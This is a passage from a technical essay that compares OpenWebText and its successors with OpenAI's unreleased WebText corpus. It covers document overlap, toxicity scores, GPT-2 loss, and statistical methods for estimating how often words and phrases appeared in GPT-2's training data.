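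EleutherAI recorded the address, subreddits, scores and posting dates for each page. A researcher could use the dates to select only links posted before 2018 and get a corpus closer to WebText than the full OpenWebText2. But EleutherAI downloaded the pages more than a year later than OpenWebText did, so more of the original pages would have changed or disappeared.

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the T5 model, Google researchers searched Common Crawl for pages with a Reddit score of at least 3, instead of downloading pages from Reddit links. One month of Common Crawl yielded only about 2 GB, because most web pages never appear on Reddit. So they used twelve months, from August 2018 to July 2019, and got 17 GB.

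| Corpus | Reddit links | Pages downloaded | Documents | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | To December 2017 | Before February 2019 | Slightly over 8 million | 40 GB |
| OpenWebText | Probably 2005 to December 2017 | Probably February to May 2019 | 8,013,769 | 39.8 GB |
| Corpus studied by Sharoff | Not reported | By March 2020 | About 8.65 million | 8.7 billion words |
| OpenWebText2, main version | 2005 to April 2020 | Probably 2020 | 17,103,059 | 65.86 GB |
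| OpenWebText2, raw version | 2005 to April 2020 | Probably 2020 | 69,547,149 | 193.89 GB |
| T5's "WebText-like" corpus | Not reported | August 2018 to July 2019 | Not reported | 17 GB |

### Why a better replica is getting harder to build

Many of the pages were already unavailable in 2019. SourcePulse's *openwebtext*, a summary of Peterson's project, reports over 23 million links and 10 million HTML pages. If those pages are what the links produced, more than half of the links failed. Some of the failed links still worked, but the sites blocked automated downloads or responded too slowly. Peterson's list also has only about half as many links as OpenAI's 45 million, perhaps because OpenAI counted repeated links or links from after 2017.

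There seems to be no more recent count for the same links, but the losses can only have grown. *Automating the Analysis of Public Saliency and Attitudes towards Biodiversity* (2024) reports that even downloads of ordinary news articles often failed because of broken links, and the researchers then looked for a saved copy in the Internet Archive. A changed page is a worse problem than a dead link, because the download succeeds and the researcher gets no warning that the text is different.

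Old copies are therefore a better starting point for a new replica than the live web. Hojel and colleagues drew on 101 snapshots of Common Crawl, the earliest from 2013. A researcher could match Reddit links against the pre-2019 snapshots and recover many pages roughly as OpenAI saw them. Google's small yield from a single month suggests this would take many snapshots, and pages that Common Crawl never visited would still be missing.

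Reddit has also restricted access to its data. According to Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, Reddit announced in April 2023 new limits and a paid tier for its API, the interface through which programs request data. Reddit cut off Pushshift on 1 May, and Pushshift's existing archives became inaccessible a week later. *On TheoryOfReddit* recounts that one reason offered for the ban was that Pushshift had been slow to delete posts when users asked.

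Reddit has tightened its restrictions since. In August 2025 it blocked the Internet Archive from saving most Reddit pages because, it said, AI companies were scraping the saved copies. *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Snurb, 2025), a conference report from that October, says that the access program Reddit had promised researchers had not appeared. Reddit's *Responsible Builder Policy* requires everyone, including researchers, to get explicit approval before using the API. In May 2026 Reddit closed a popular way of getting data without an account, according to *Why Reddit blocked unauthenticated JSON in 2026*.

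The old Pushshift files still circulate. Archive Team lists torrents that cover June 2005 to December 2022, with separate files for the first three months of 2023. A successor project, Arctic Shift, publishes monthly files; the May 2026 file came out on 11 June, according to GitPedia's *Arctic shift*. Source Cooperative hosts a combined archive that runs to December 2025.

A replica of WebText needs only links from before 2018, which these archives include, so the restrictions are a more serious obstacle to building a corpus from recent posts. They still make it harder to check old records against Reddit itself, and Fast Company Middle East warns that researchers who rely on torrents have no assurance of their quality or legality.

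Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for the_pile_openwebtext2* marks its copy of OpenWebText2 as defunct because the source files are no longer available. OpenWebText is less likely to disappear because it has copies on both Hugging Face and the research archive Zenodo. The Zenodo copy is a 12.9 GB compressed version deposited by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues (*OpenWebText*, 2020).

### Who still uses OpenWebText

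Brown University reported that OpenWebText was the most downloaded of about 20,000 datasets on Hugging Face from February into April 2023, four years after its release. Downloads peaked at roughly 1.2 million in February. An undated dataset listing, *OpenWebText*, shows 72,481 downloads and three papers that use the dataset, the first recorded in 2025. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a dataset, since one automated program can download it thousands of times.

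Programmers use OpenWebText to train GPT-2-sized models from scratch, often with nanoGPT, a compact training program by Andrej Karpathy. Unlike OpenAI's GPT-2, these models have training data that anyone can search.

The Hugging Face version of OpenWebText has no separate test set, so people who train on it have to make their own. The nanoGPT split, recorded in DagsHub's *openwebtext dataset*, uses 9,035,582,198 tokens for training and holds out 4,434,897, about 0.05%. OpenAI's GPT-2 may have trained on some of the held-out pages, because the split only keeps them out of the new model's training data.

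## How closely does OpenWebText match WebText?

At least 29% of WebText's documents also appear in OpenWebText, and the true share is probably higher. The two corpora are almost the same size, but the few properties that researchers have measured in both sometimes differ by a factor of two or more. GPT-2 also predicts OpenWebText less well than it predicts WebText.

How closely OpenWebText matches WebText depends on what is compared. A match could mean that the two corpora contain the same documents, that they have the same statistics, such as word frequencies or the share of pages about sport, or that models trained on them turn out similar.

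Two corpora can match in one of these ways without matching in the others. If OpenAI had split WebText into two random halves, the halves would have had nearly the same statistics but few documents in common. Two corpora could share 90% of their documents and still differ greatly in how often they contain some rare string, if most of its occurrences were in the other 10%. And two models can get the same score on a test after training on quite different text.

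### Shared documents

At least 2.3 million WebText documents, or about 29%, were also in OpenWebText, according to *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). This appears to be the only direct comparison of the two sets of documents. OpenAI has let a few outside researchers work with WebText, including McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), who thank OpenAI for access in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues don't explain how they got WebText, but they seem to have had all of it, since they scored at least 80 GB of text across the two corpora and each is about 40 GB.

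Their copy of WebText had no web addresses, so they compared the text itself. They broke each document into overlapping sequences of five characters and used MinHash, with 128 hash functions, to pick out pairs that were likely to match. They then computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair and kept the pairs that reached 0.9. (They call this a Jaccard "distance", which normally means one minus the similarity. But on that reading two documents would match if they shared a tenth of their sequences, as many unrelated English articles do, and the overlap would have come out far above 29%.)

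Gehman and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound, and the main reason is the strict threshold. Suppose OpenAI's version of a page has N distinct sequences, and Gokaslan and Cohen's version has the same N plus another 12%, from a reader's comment or a note about the author. Then

J = N / 1.12N ≈ 0.89

and the comparison misses the page, although OpenWebText contains all of WebText's version. The most extra material a page can have and still match is about 11%, or roughly 90 words on a page of average length. A page also fails if each version has 6% that the other lacks.

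Small differences scattered through a page lower the similarity faster. One changed character alters up to five sequences, so changing about one character in 95 lowers the similarity to 0.9. An article full of quotations can easily have that many quotation marks and apostrophes. If one pipeline converted curly marks to straight ones and the other left them alone, the comparison would have missed many such articles. It isn't clear whether the pipelines differed this way, but anyone could check by counting curly marks in OpenWebText and in the WebText test sample.

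*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a comparison of large text corpora, reports an extreme example of this undercounting. C4, a cleaned-up web corpus, was built from part of the web data used for the English section of a later corpus, mC4. That section is only ten times as large as C4, yet documents from C4 make up just 0.04% of it. The paper's tentative explanation is that text is formatted differently in the two corpora.

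The same paper found that half of OpenWebText's unique documents also occur in The Pile, a large training corpus that includes EleutherAI's *OpenWebText2*. OpenWebText and OpenWebText2 share an extraction method that differs from OpenAI's, which may be one reason OpenWebText has more in common with The Pile than with WebText. But the two studies measured overlap differently, and The Pile is much larger than WebText, so it was more likely to contain the same pages.

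The WebText test sample would allow a better estimate. A researcher could look for each of its 250,000 documents in OpenWebText and measure containment instead of Jaccard similarity:

C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Here A is the set of sequences in the WebText document and B is the set in the OpenWebText document. Extra text in B does not lower C, so the page with the 12% longer extraction would score 1. Containment also works despite the sample's limit of 1,024 tokens per document, which would distort a Jaccard comparison of long pages. If the sample is random, and OpenAI cut long documents instead of leaving them out, the sample would give the overlap for the whole corpus to within about 0.2 percentage points.

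### Differences in content

The corpora are close in token count as well as in bytes. McCoy and colleagues counted 7.7 billion words in WebText's training portion, with about 1.1 GPT-2 tokens per word. Including the 5% that OpenAI held out, WebText has roughly 8.9 billion tokens, compared with 9.04 billion for OpenWebText. This difference is within the rounding error of the 1.1 figure.

The clearest evidence that the two corpora differ in content comes from Gehman and colleagues, who ran both through Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting abusive comments. For each of several labels, it gives a text a score between 0 and 1, which users can read as a probability. The table shows the estimated share of documents that scored at least 0.5.

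| Label | OpenWebText | WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Severe toxicity | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Profanity | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Sexual content | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Insult | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Threat | 5.5% | 4.2% |
| Flirtation | 7.9% | 4.3% |

WebText has about twice OpenWebText's rate of toxic documents, or some 340,000 compared with 170,000. One would expect WebText to have the lower rate, because OpenAI used a blocklist of offensive subreddits. OpenWebText has the higher rate of flirtation, which covers compliments on someone's appearance and sexual innuendo.

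The toxicity labels are fairly reliable for OpenWebText. Three of the researchers judged 100 of its documents and agreed with the tool 88% of the time. They did not report a similar check for WebText or for the other labels, so the flirtation result is weaker evidence. The tool was trained on short comments and tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minorities or is written in African American English. These biases matter less in a comparison than in an absolute count, since the same tool scored both corpora.

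The rates in the WebText column are oddly uniform, with all eight labels between 4.1% and 5.0%, while in OpenWebText they range from 1.4% to 7.9%. Severe toxicity should be much rarer than toxicity, and in OpenWebText its rate is a third lower, but in WebText the two rates are almost the same. About 4% of WebText may consist of unusual pages, such as spam or pornography, that score high on nearly every label, or the scoring may be faulty. In either case, ordinary articles in the two corpora would be more alike than they appear from the headline figures. A researcher could check by scoring the WebText test sample, where 4% would be about 10,000 documents, and reading the high-scoring ones.

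Nobody has tested what caused the differences, so any explanation is conjecture. OpenWebText's higher minimum length may have contributed, since a single rude sentence affects a short page's score more than a long page's. Its later download date may also have contributed, since websites may have taken down offensive pages in the meantime. Near-duplicate removal could matter too, because spam often repeats the same text with slight changes.

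The extraction programs could have changed the scores in either direction. Newspaper tends to keep one post from a forum thread and discard the rest, so OpenWebText probably has fewer arguments between users than the original pages did. WebText may have more of these arguments if Dragnet kept the posts that Newspaper dropped. None of this explains why flirtation is more common in OpenWebText.

The two corpora may also cover different periods. Gehman and colleagues write that the corpora draw on different but overlapping spans of Reddit, but they don't give dates. This conflicts with OpenWebText2's documentation, which gives December 2017 as the end date for both. If OpenWebText ended later, it would contain more pages about recent events and could share fewer documents with WebText.

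Some evidence suggests that OpenWebText contains a great deal of news. Gehman and colleagues report that nearly all of its most common websites are news sites, while OpenAI's list for WebText starts with Google, Archive, Blogspot and GitHub. But OpenAI's list seems to count links, and news sites might also have topped a ranking based on WebText's documents.

Sharoff studied the subjects covered by the larger "OpenWebText" built with Peterson's program, using topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Three of the six largest topics were news: one about crime and the courts, one about Robert Mueller's investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and one that mixed Trump, Israel and migration. The British web corpus in the same study, ukWac, had more about education and public services.

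These results may not apply to WebText. Mueller became special counsel in May 2017, only seven months before WebText's cut-off date. The size of the topic about his investigation suggests that many of the links in Sharoff's corpus are from 2018 or later. WebText may well lean toward American politics too, but probably toward earlier events.

The documents found in both corpora provide some information about WebText that OpenAI never published. Gehman and colleagues used Reddit's records to look up where users had posted the web addresses in OpenWebText. At least 63,000 of the shared documents (2.7%) had appeared on subreddits that Reddit later banned or "quarantined" (restricted access to), compared with at least 212,000 documents (2.6%) in OpenWebText as a whole.

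The two rates are so close that OpenAI's blocklist probably did little to keep out pages from these subreddits. The shared documents include at least 40,000 posted on r/The_Donald, a quarantined political forum, and 4,000 posted on the banned r/WhiteRights, though users may also have posted some of them elsewhere on Reddit. About 272,000 of the shared documents came from news sites that outside raters rated low or mixed in reliability.

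### GPT-2's loss on the two corpora

If OpenWebText had the same statistics as WebText, GPT-2 should predict new text from either corpus about equally well. In the notes to *nanoGPT*, Karpathy reports that GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.11 to 3.12 on OpenWebText. When he trained it further on OpenWebText, the loss fell to about 2.85, which lowered the perplexity from about 22.4 to 17.3.

That is a large improvement, since GPT-2 medium, which has almost three times as many parameters, scores 2.84 on OpenWebText without further training. Karpathy attributes the improvement to a "domain gap" between the two corpora. He had earlier tried a little further training, saw no dramatic gain and took this as a sign that the corpora were very similar, though he said the question needed a more thorough attempt. The later figure probably reflects longer training, but he does not report how long either run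 was.

Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 18.04 (a loss of 2.89) on held-out WebText documents that OpenAI has not released. They also trained two copies of the model further on about 150,000 OpenWebText documents each, one on the most toxic and one on the least toxic. These copies did slightly worse on the WebText documents, with perplexities of 18.53 and 18.57.

| Model | Loss on WebText | Loss on OpenWebText |
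|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2.89 | 3.11–3.12 |
| GPT-2 small after further training on OpenWebText | 2.92 | About 2.85 |
| Model of the same size trained only on OpenWebText | Not reported | About 2.85 |

The two figures in the middle row come from different models, since Karpathy and Gehman's team each did their own further training.

GPT-2 small's loss is 0.22 nats higher on OpenWebText than on WebText, so the probability it gives the correct next token is about 20% lower on average (geometric mean). The comparison is rough because two teams measured the losses with different code. Karpathy's program joins the documents into one stream and tests the model on stretches of 1,024 tokens. A stretch can begin mid-article, so the model has to predict the next words without having seen the opening. Gehman's team doesn't describe how it divided its documents, and a different method could easily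 shift the result by several hundredths of a nat.

The toxicity results raise a more serious doubt. GPT-2 small had a perplexity of 20.25 on a non-toxic subset of the WebText documents, worse than its 18.04 on the whole set. Gehman and colleagues don't define the subset. If it excludes only the 4.3% of documents that scored as toxic, and those are of average length, the model's loss on them must be about 0.3 nats. Only extremely predictable text, such as phrases repeated many times, would give a loss that low. This would fit the idea that WebText contains a block of spam. Without the excluded documents, GPT-2's loss on WebText would be 3.01 nats, and the gap between the corpora would shrink from 0.22 nats to about 0.1.

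The gain from further training is also hard to interpret. Radford and colleagues wrote that even their largest model still underfitted WebText, so GPT-2 small might have improved with more training on almost any similar text. To separate the effect of extra training from that of the change in corpus, a researcher could train GPT-2 small further on part of the WebText test sample, using Karpathy's settings, and measure its loss on the rest. If the loss fell by 0.1 nats, for example, only about 0.16 of the 0.26-nat drop on OpenWebText would be due to a difference between the corpora.

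Formatting differences alone can raise the loss, so a real gap would not necessarily mean that the corpora differ in subject matter. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens. If WebText mostly had straight apostrophes and OpenWebText curly ones, GPT-2 would predict many contractions badly until it was trained further on OpenWebText. Differences in line breaks would have a similar effect. Comparing the loss on each token before and after further training would show whether the improvement was mostly in punctuation or in words. An improvement mostly in punctuation would be less worrying for interpretability researchers, unless they were studying features that respond to punctuation.

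### Models trained on OpenWebText

Gokaslan and Cohen tested OpenGPT-2, the model they trained on OpenWebText, on some of the benchmarks in the GPT-2 paper. They report "similar perplexities over most datasets" despite the differences in training data. OpenAI had not yet released its largest model, so they presumably compared OpenGPT-2 with OpenAI's published scores. OpenAI had not fully explained how it calculated those scores.

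OpenGPT-2 differed from GPT-2 in its training settings as well as its data. Its creators adapted the code of Grover, another large language model, and kept most of Grover's training settings. The similar scores are encouraging because they suggest that neither the new data nor the new settings did much harm, although an improvement from one could in principle have offset harm from the other.

When a copy of GPT-2 performs badly, the cause may be the training settings rather than the data. Another programmer tried to copy GPT-2's largest model in 2019 and published the results in *Addendum*. The copy had a perplexity of 43.79 on WikiText-2, compared with 18.67 for GPT-2. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of passages from novels, the copy scored 109.47 and GPT-2 scored 8.63. The programmer blamed the training setup and believed the faults would be easy to fix.

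In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText. The model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage, but did not reproduce GPT-2's results on LAMBADA or its perplexity on WikiText.

The match on HellaSwag is weak evidence that the corpora are alike, because a model trained on quite different text did about as well. In *gpt2-small-fineweb-edu-10b*, submarat trained a model of the same size on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. It was close to GPT-2 on HellaSwag, better on tests of school knowledge, and worse on LAMBADA and WikiText. Those last two seem more sensitive to the training data, and the OpenWebText model did not match GPT-2 on either. That could reflect a real difference between OpenWebText and WebText, but a difference in training or in how the tests were run could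 also explain it.

In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, a series of posts from July 2026, the programmer Giles Thomas compares GPT-2 small with his own models. His models are somewhat larger, and several have a lower loss on held-out web text, but GPT-2 small gives better answers after he trains them all to follow instructions. Thomas later found a bug in his evaluation. Fixing it changed the ranking of his own models but left GPT-2 small ahead.

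The series doesn't isolate the effect of WebText, because Thomas trained his models on FineWeb, a general web corpus, and on FineWeb-Edu, never on OpenWebText. He suggests that better data may partly explain why GPT-2 small follows instructions better than his models, but he first tested whether longer training could explain it. He doubled one model's training in two ways, once with twice as much text and once by repeating the same text. The loss on held-out text improved to about 3.33, compared with 3.50 for GPT-2 small. But the new models scored 18.75 and 18.45 out of 100 for following instructions, while GPT-2 small scored 25.66.

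He considers the experiment inconclusive because OpenAI may have trained GPT-2 for much longer than he could afford to. He roughly estimates that OpenAI made 42 passes over WebText, while Carlini and colleagues reported 12.

His results show that two models with similar losses can differ in other ways. Karpathy's model reached the same loss on OpenWebText as a further-trained GPT-2 small, but the two may also differ in what they learned or how they represent it. Karpathy's model is useful for studying how data shapes features because its training data is public. But a feature in that model may have no counterpart in GPT-2, so the feature's history isn't evidence about GPT-2's training.

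Isolating the effect of the data requires changing the data and keeping everything else the same. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the FineWeb team tested each step in building their corpus this way, by training models with and without it. A full test of OpenWebText would require training one model on OpenWebText and another on WebText with the same settings, which only someone with access to WebText can do.

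Researchers could use public data to run a small, direct test of whether the choice of corpus changes the resulting model. They could train one model on most of the WebText test sample and another on an equal amount of OpenWebText, after limiting both to documents of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Testing each model on held-out text from both corpora would show how much worse it does on the corpus it wasn't trained on. Training several models on each corpus, with different random starting values, would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The models would be weak because the test sample is so small.

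## How common were particular words and phrases in GPT-2's training data?

Researchers can estimate how often a common word appeared in GPT-2's training data to within a few percent. For a string that appeared in fewer than about 100 of WebText's 8 million documents, they can usually get only a rough estimate, and they may find no evidence of a string that appeared hundreds of times on a single page. Most studies of GPT-2 count tokens in OpenWebText or another web corpus and assume that the numbers also hold for WebText.

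### Parts of GPT-2 that track how common a token is

The unigram distribution of a corpus gives each vocabulary entry's share of the corpus's tokens. This distribution is the best prediction a model can make without information about the preceding text, and GPT-2 seems to store an approximation of it.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, traced part of this knowledge to one set of parameters at the very end of the model. After the last layer, GPT-2 rescales its list of numbers for the current token. It then adds a fixed list b, which is the same for every text. To score each possible next token i, it multiplies the result entry by entry with that token's own list wᵢ and adds up the products. If h is the rescaled list, then

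scoreᵢ = (h + b) · wᵢ = h · wᵢ + b · wᵢ

The term h · wᵢ depends on the text, but b · wᵢ is a constant bonus or penalty for token i. Kobayashi and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, common tokens tend to get larger bonuses. They then removed b, averaged the model's predictions over 5,000 texts, and measured the KL divergence between that average and the unigram distribution. KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical.

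| Model | Rank correlation of bonus and frequency | KL divergence with b | KL divergence without b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Kobayashi and colleagues took both the texts and the frequencies from OpenWebText, which they describe as GPT-2's training corpus, and did not try another source. The effect in GPT-2 small is so large that a better estimate of WebText's frequencies would hardly change the conclusion. The increase of 0.03 for the two largest models is less certain.

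Another of their experiments shows that the bonuses can distinguish between very different corpora. In GPT-2 small, the bonuses had a correlation of only 0.38 with word frequencies in abstracts of machine learning papers. After the model was trained further on those abstracts, this correlation rose to 0.62, while the correlation with OpenWebText fell from 0.78 to 0.73. WebText and OpenWebText are much more alike, so the bonuses may not distinguish between them. Recalculating the 0.78 correlation with word frequencies from the WebText test sample would be an easy way to check.

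Removing b also raised GPT-2 small's perplexity on OpenWebText from 19.4 to 65.9. A perplexity of 19.4 is a loss of 2.97, well below Karpathy's 3.11 to 3.12, perhaps because Kobayashi and colleagues started each text at its beginning. If so, the gap between GPT-2's loss on WebText and on OpenWebText is smaller than Karpathy's figure suggests.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, looked for individual units, or neurons, that push GPT-2's predictions toward or away from the unigram distribution. They described this distribution as a direction v in the model's scores, with one entry for each token:

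vᵢ = ln pᵢ − (average of ln p over the vocabulary)

Here pᵢ is the token's frequency. Adding a multiple of v to the scores makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely. To test a neuron, Stolfo and colleagues fixed it at its average activity and recorded how much the loss changed. They then repeated the test with the scores held constant along v. If the loss changed much less the second time, most of the neuron's effect had passed through v, and they called the neuron a token frequency neuron.

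"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" mainly analyzes Pythia 410M, whose training corpus, The Pile, was public. It also reports neurons in GPT-2 small with about 60% of their effect passing through v, the direction in the logits that represents token frequency. But the model's entropy neurons, which make its predictions more or less confident, had a larger influence than these neurons did on how far the predictions were from the unigram distribution.

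For GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues took the frequencies from a random 500-million-token subset of OpenWebText, "as a proxy for the original distribution". They reasoned that GPT-2's training data also contained a lot of web text, but did not test the choice. They used text from C4 to measure the neurons' effects, so the result depends on three corpora, WebText, OpenWebText and C4.

Inaccurate frequencies matter more in this method than in an average of predictions, which common tokens dominate, because the direction v gives every vocabulary entry equal weight and most of the 50,257 entries are uncommon. A token that occurs once per 100 million tokens should appear about 5 times in the subset, with a typical error of 45%. Counting in all of OpenWebText would give about 90 occurrences and reduce the error to about 11%. These errors assume that occurrences are independent, and they will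 be larger if a few documents contain most of them. A token with a count of zero is also a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

More recent work suggests that an approximate corpus may be good enough for common tokens. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in each of 14 models, none of them GPT-2, that could reproduce log token frequencies. They left out the rarest 30% of each vocabulary and used counts from The Pile for every model, although only the Pythia models are known to have trained on it.

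The direction explained 75% to 81% of the variation in log frequency for Pythia and 86% to 92% for Llama, so having the right corpus gave Pythia no visible advantage. But Liu and colleagues typically counted about 3 million tokens for Pythia and 200 million for Llama. The smaller sample made Pythia's counts noisier, which may have lowered its scores enough to hide an advantage.

### Pairs of tokens

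Some of GPT-2's simplest predictions depend only on the current token. After "Hong", for example, "Kong" is a good guess whatever came before. These predictions can be compared with bigram statistics, which record how often one token follows another:

P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched GPT-2 for a small set of parameters that could make bigram predictions with all the others except the token embeddings set to zero. In GPT-2 small, about 905,000 of the 85 million parameters they searched were enough. This subnetwork's losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.95 with those of a bigram model, compared with 0.62 for the whole of GPT-2 small.

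They trained the search to match bigram statistics from OSCAR, another collection of web text. The high correlation therefore shows that GPT-2 contains parameters that can reproduce OSCAR's bigrams, but not that GPT-2 learned the same bigrams from WebText.

One of their control experiments makes the match look even less specific. When they gave Pythia 1B random parameters everywhere except in the lists for individual tokens, the search still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.99. Better evidence that GPT-2 relies on these parameters is that removing them from the trained model badly damages its predictions.

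Bigram frequencies take much more data to estimate than single-token frequencies. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs, while WebText has about 9 billion tokens, so most pairs must be very rare or absent. If a token occurs 100,000 times in the WebText test sample and another follows it 1% of the time, that probability can be estimated to within about 3% of its true value, but a pair that occurs only twice provides almost no information about its probability.

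### What the WebText test sample can resolve

The WebText test sample (250,000 documents that OpenAI held out of training) contains about 3% as many documents as WebText. If OpenAI chose them at random, they are an unbiased guide to the rest. Suppose a string appears in D documents in total, and each has a probability f = 0.03 of being in the sample. Then

expected number in the sample = fD

chance that the sample has none = (1 − f)^D

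typical relative error of the estimate = √((1 − f) / (fD))

| WebText documents with the string | Expected in sample | Chance of none in sample | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 74% | 180% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 40% | 104% |
| 100 | 3 | 5% | 57% |
| 300 | 9 | 0.01% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 30 | Negligible | 18% |
| 10,000 | 300 | Negligible | 6% |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | Negligible | 2% |

A researcher can use the number of sampled documents that contain a string to estimate how many WebText documents contain it. If three sampled documents contain the string, the estimate for WebText is about 100, with a 95% range of about 20 to 290. If thirty do, the estimate is about 1,000, with a range of roughly 670 to 1,430. If none do, the researcher can be 95% confident that the string appears in fewer than about 100 WebText documents, but GPT-2 may still have been trained on it.

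All of this applies to the number of documents that contain a string. The total number of occurrences can be far less certain, because some documents repeat a string many times. If document j contains it cⱼ times, the standard error of the estimated total is

√( ((1 − f) / f) × Σ cⱼ² )

Squaring the counts gives great weight to a few repetitive pages. Suppose 99 documents contain a username once each, and one forum page contains it 500 times. The true total is 599, but the standard error is about 2,800. The forum page will be outside the sample 97% of the time, and the estimate will then be about 100. If the page is in the sample, the estimate will be over 16,000.

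In the extreme case, a string occurs hundreds of times in a single training document and nowhere else. The sample then does not contain it, since OpenAI kept the sample separate from the training documents. This is a serious limitation, because GPT-2 could plausibly have memorized such a string.

A bootstrap can show whether repetition is a problem for a particular string. The researcher draws 250,000 documents from the sample at random, allowing repeats, and counts the string in them, then does this a thousand times and finds the range that contains the middle 95% of the totals. A wide range for a fairly common string means that a few documents contain many of its occurrences. But a bootstrap only reuses documents in the sample, so it can't detect a repetitive page outside it.

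The sample also includes only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, so its frequencies are most reliable for words that are about as likely to appear late in a document as early.

### What counting in OpenWebText adds

OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, at least 35 times as many as the sample. A count over the whole corpus has no sampling error, but word frequencies in OpenWebText may differ from those in WebText. If a word is 20% more common in OpenWebText, even a full count will overestimate its WebText frequency by 20%.

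The WebText sample is a better source than OpenWebText once its typical error is smaller than the difference between the two corpora. If a string's frequency differs by 20%, the string must appear in about 800 WebText documents for this to hold. If it differs by 50%, about 130 documents are enough.

Nobody seems to have measured how large these differences usually are for individual words. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that the 500 most frequent words make up about 59% of OpenWebText and 58% of the educational pages in FineWeb-Edu. The top 2,500 words make up about 76% and 75%. WebText's totals are probably close to these, since they are so similar in two corpora with very different content. But corpora with the same totals can still have different most frequent words, or the same words in a different order.

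GPT-2's token numbers provide another rough check, because they roughly follow how common the tokens were in the text used to build the tokenizer. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) counted GPT-2's tokens in OpenWebText and found a rank correlation of −0.725 between a token's number and its frequency. The match would be imperfect even in WebText. For example, a fragment such as "th" gets a low number, but most of its occurrences later become part of longer tokens such as "the".

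OpenWebText is more useful than the sample for rare strings because it contains at least 29% of WebText's documents. If a string appears in D WebText documents, and each has a 29% chance of being in OpenWebText, the chance that OpenWebText contains none of them is 0.71^D. This falls below 5% when D reaches 9, compared with 99 for the sample. A string missing from OpenWebText was therefore probably very rare in WebText.

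This calculation assumes that documents go missing independently, which isn't always true. If a string comes mostly from one website that blocked Gokaslan and Cohen's downloads, all of that site's pages will be missing. Strings typical of very short pages will also be underrepresented, since OpenWebText excludes documents with fewer than 128 tokens.

Finding a rare string in OpenWebText is weaker evidence that the string was in WebText. The two corpora are about the same size, so the known overlap is also about 29% of OpenWebText. If a string appears in only one OpenWebText document, that document may well not have been in WebText.

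Some entries in GPT-2's vocabulary seem to have been almost absent from its training data. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that many of 141 "glitch tokens", which can make a model behave erratically, never occur in OpenWebText. Outsiders cannot confirm this with an exact count of WebText. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports exact counts for Pythia's corpus of about 300 billion tokens, in which 214 of the 50,277 vocabulary entries never occur.

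### Comparing the two sources

The GPT-2 studies described here take their frequencies from OpenWebText or OSCAR without checking them against the WebText test sample. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), which examines how GPT-2 XL handles rare tokens, at least states that OpenWebText stands in for data that isn't public.

The check would be straightforward. A researcher would cut OpenWebText's documents to 1,024 tokens and drop those in the sample that are too short for OpenWebText. For every token found in at least 1,000 documents of the sample, the researcher would then calculate

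d = ln(frequency in OpenWebText / frequency in the sample)

A d of 0.1 means the token is about 10% more common in OpenWebText. Sampling error alone should make d vary by about 0.03 or less for most of these tokens, and by more for tokens that a few documents repeat heavily. Any variation beyond that would reflect a real difference between the corpora. The results would also show which kinds of token, such as punctuation, names or slang, differ most in frequency.

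Most long phrases are too rare to appear in the sample, so they need a different check. Radford and colleagues report that the Gettysburg Address occurs about 40 times in WebText. If these are in separate documents, the sample should contain about one copy, with a 30% chance of containing none. OpenWebText should have roughly 40, unless the removal of near-duplicates discarded some. A much lower count would suggest that well-known passages are repeated less often in OpenWebText than they were in WebText.

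A single speech is a limited test. For a broader one, researchers could calculate the eight-word overlap between OpenWebText and the six benchmarks that OpenAI compared with WebText. Percentages similar to OpenAI's would suggest that OpenWebText is a good guide to whether a long phrase was in WebText, though not to how often it appeared.

### Which source to use

| What to count | Best source | How to report the result |
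|---|---|---|
| Tokens and words in at least 30 documents of the WebText test sample | The sample, with OpenWebText as a check | An estimate with a 95% range |
| Rarer tokens and short strings | OpenWebText, with the sample as a check | An order of magnitude, with the document counts from both corpora |
| Long phrases | OpenWebText for whether the phrase was present; a replica that keeps near-duplicates for how often | The number of documents in each replica, without a precise estimate for WebText |

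The raw version of OpenWebText2, filtered by score and date, is a suitable replica for estimating how many times a phrase appeared in WebText. The count would probably still be too high if OpenAI removed near-duplicates as well as exact copies.

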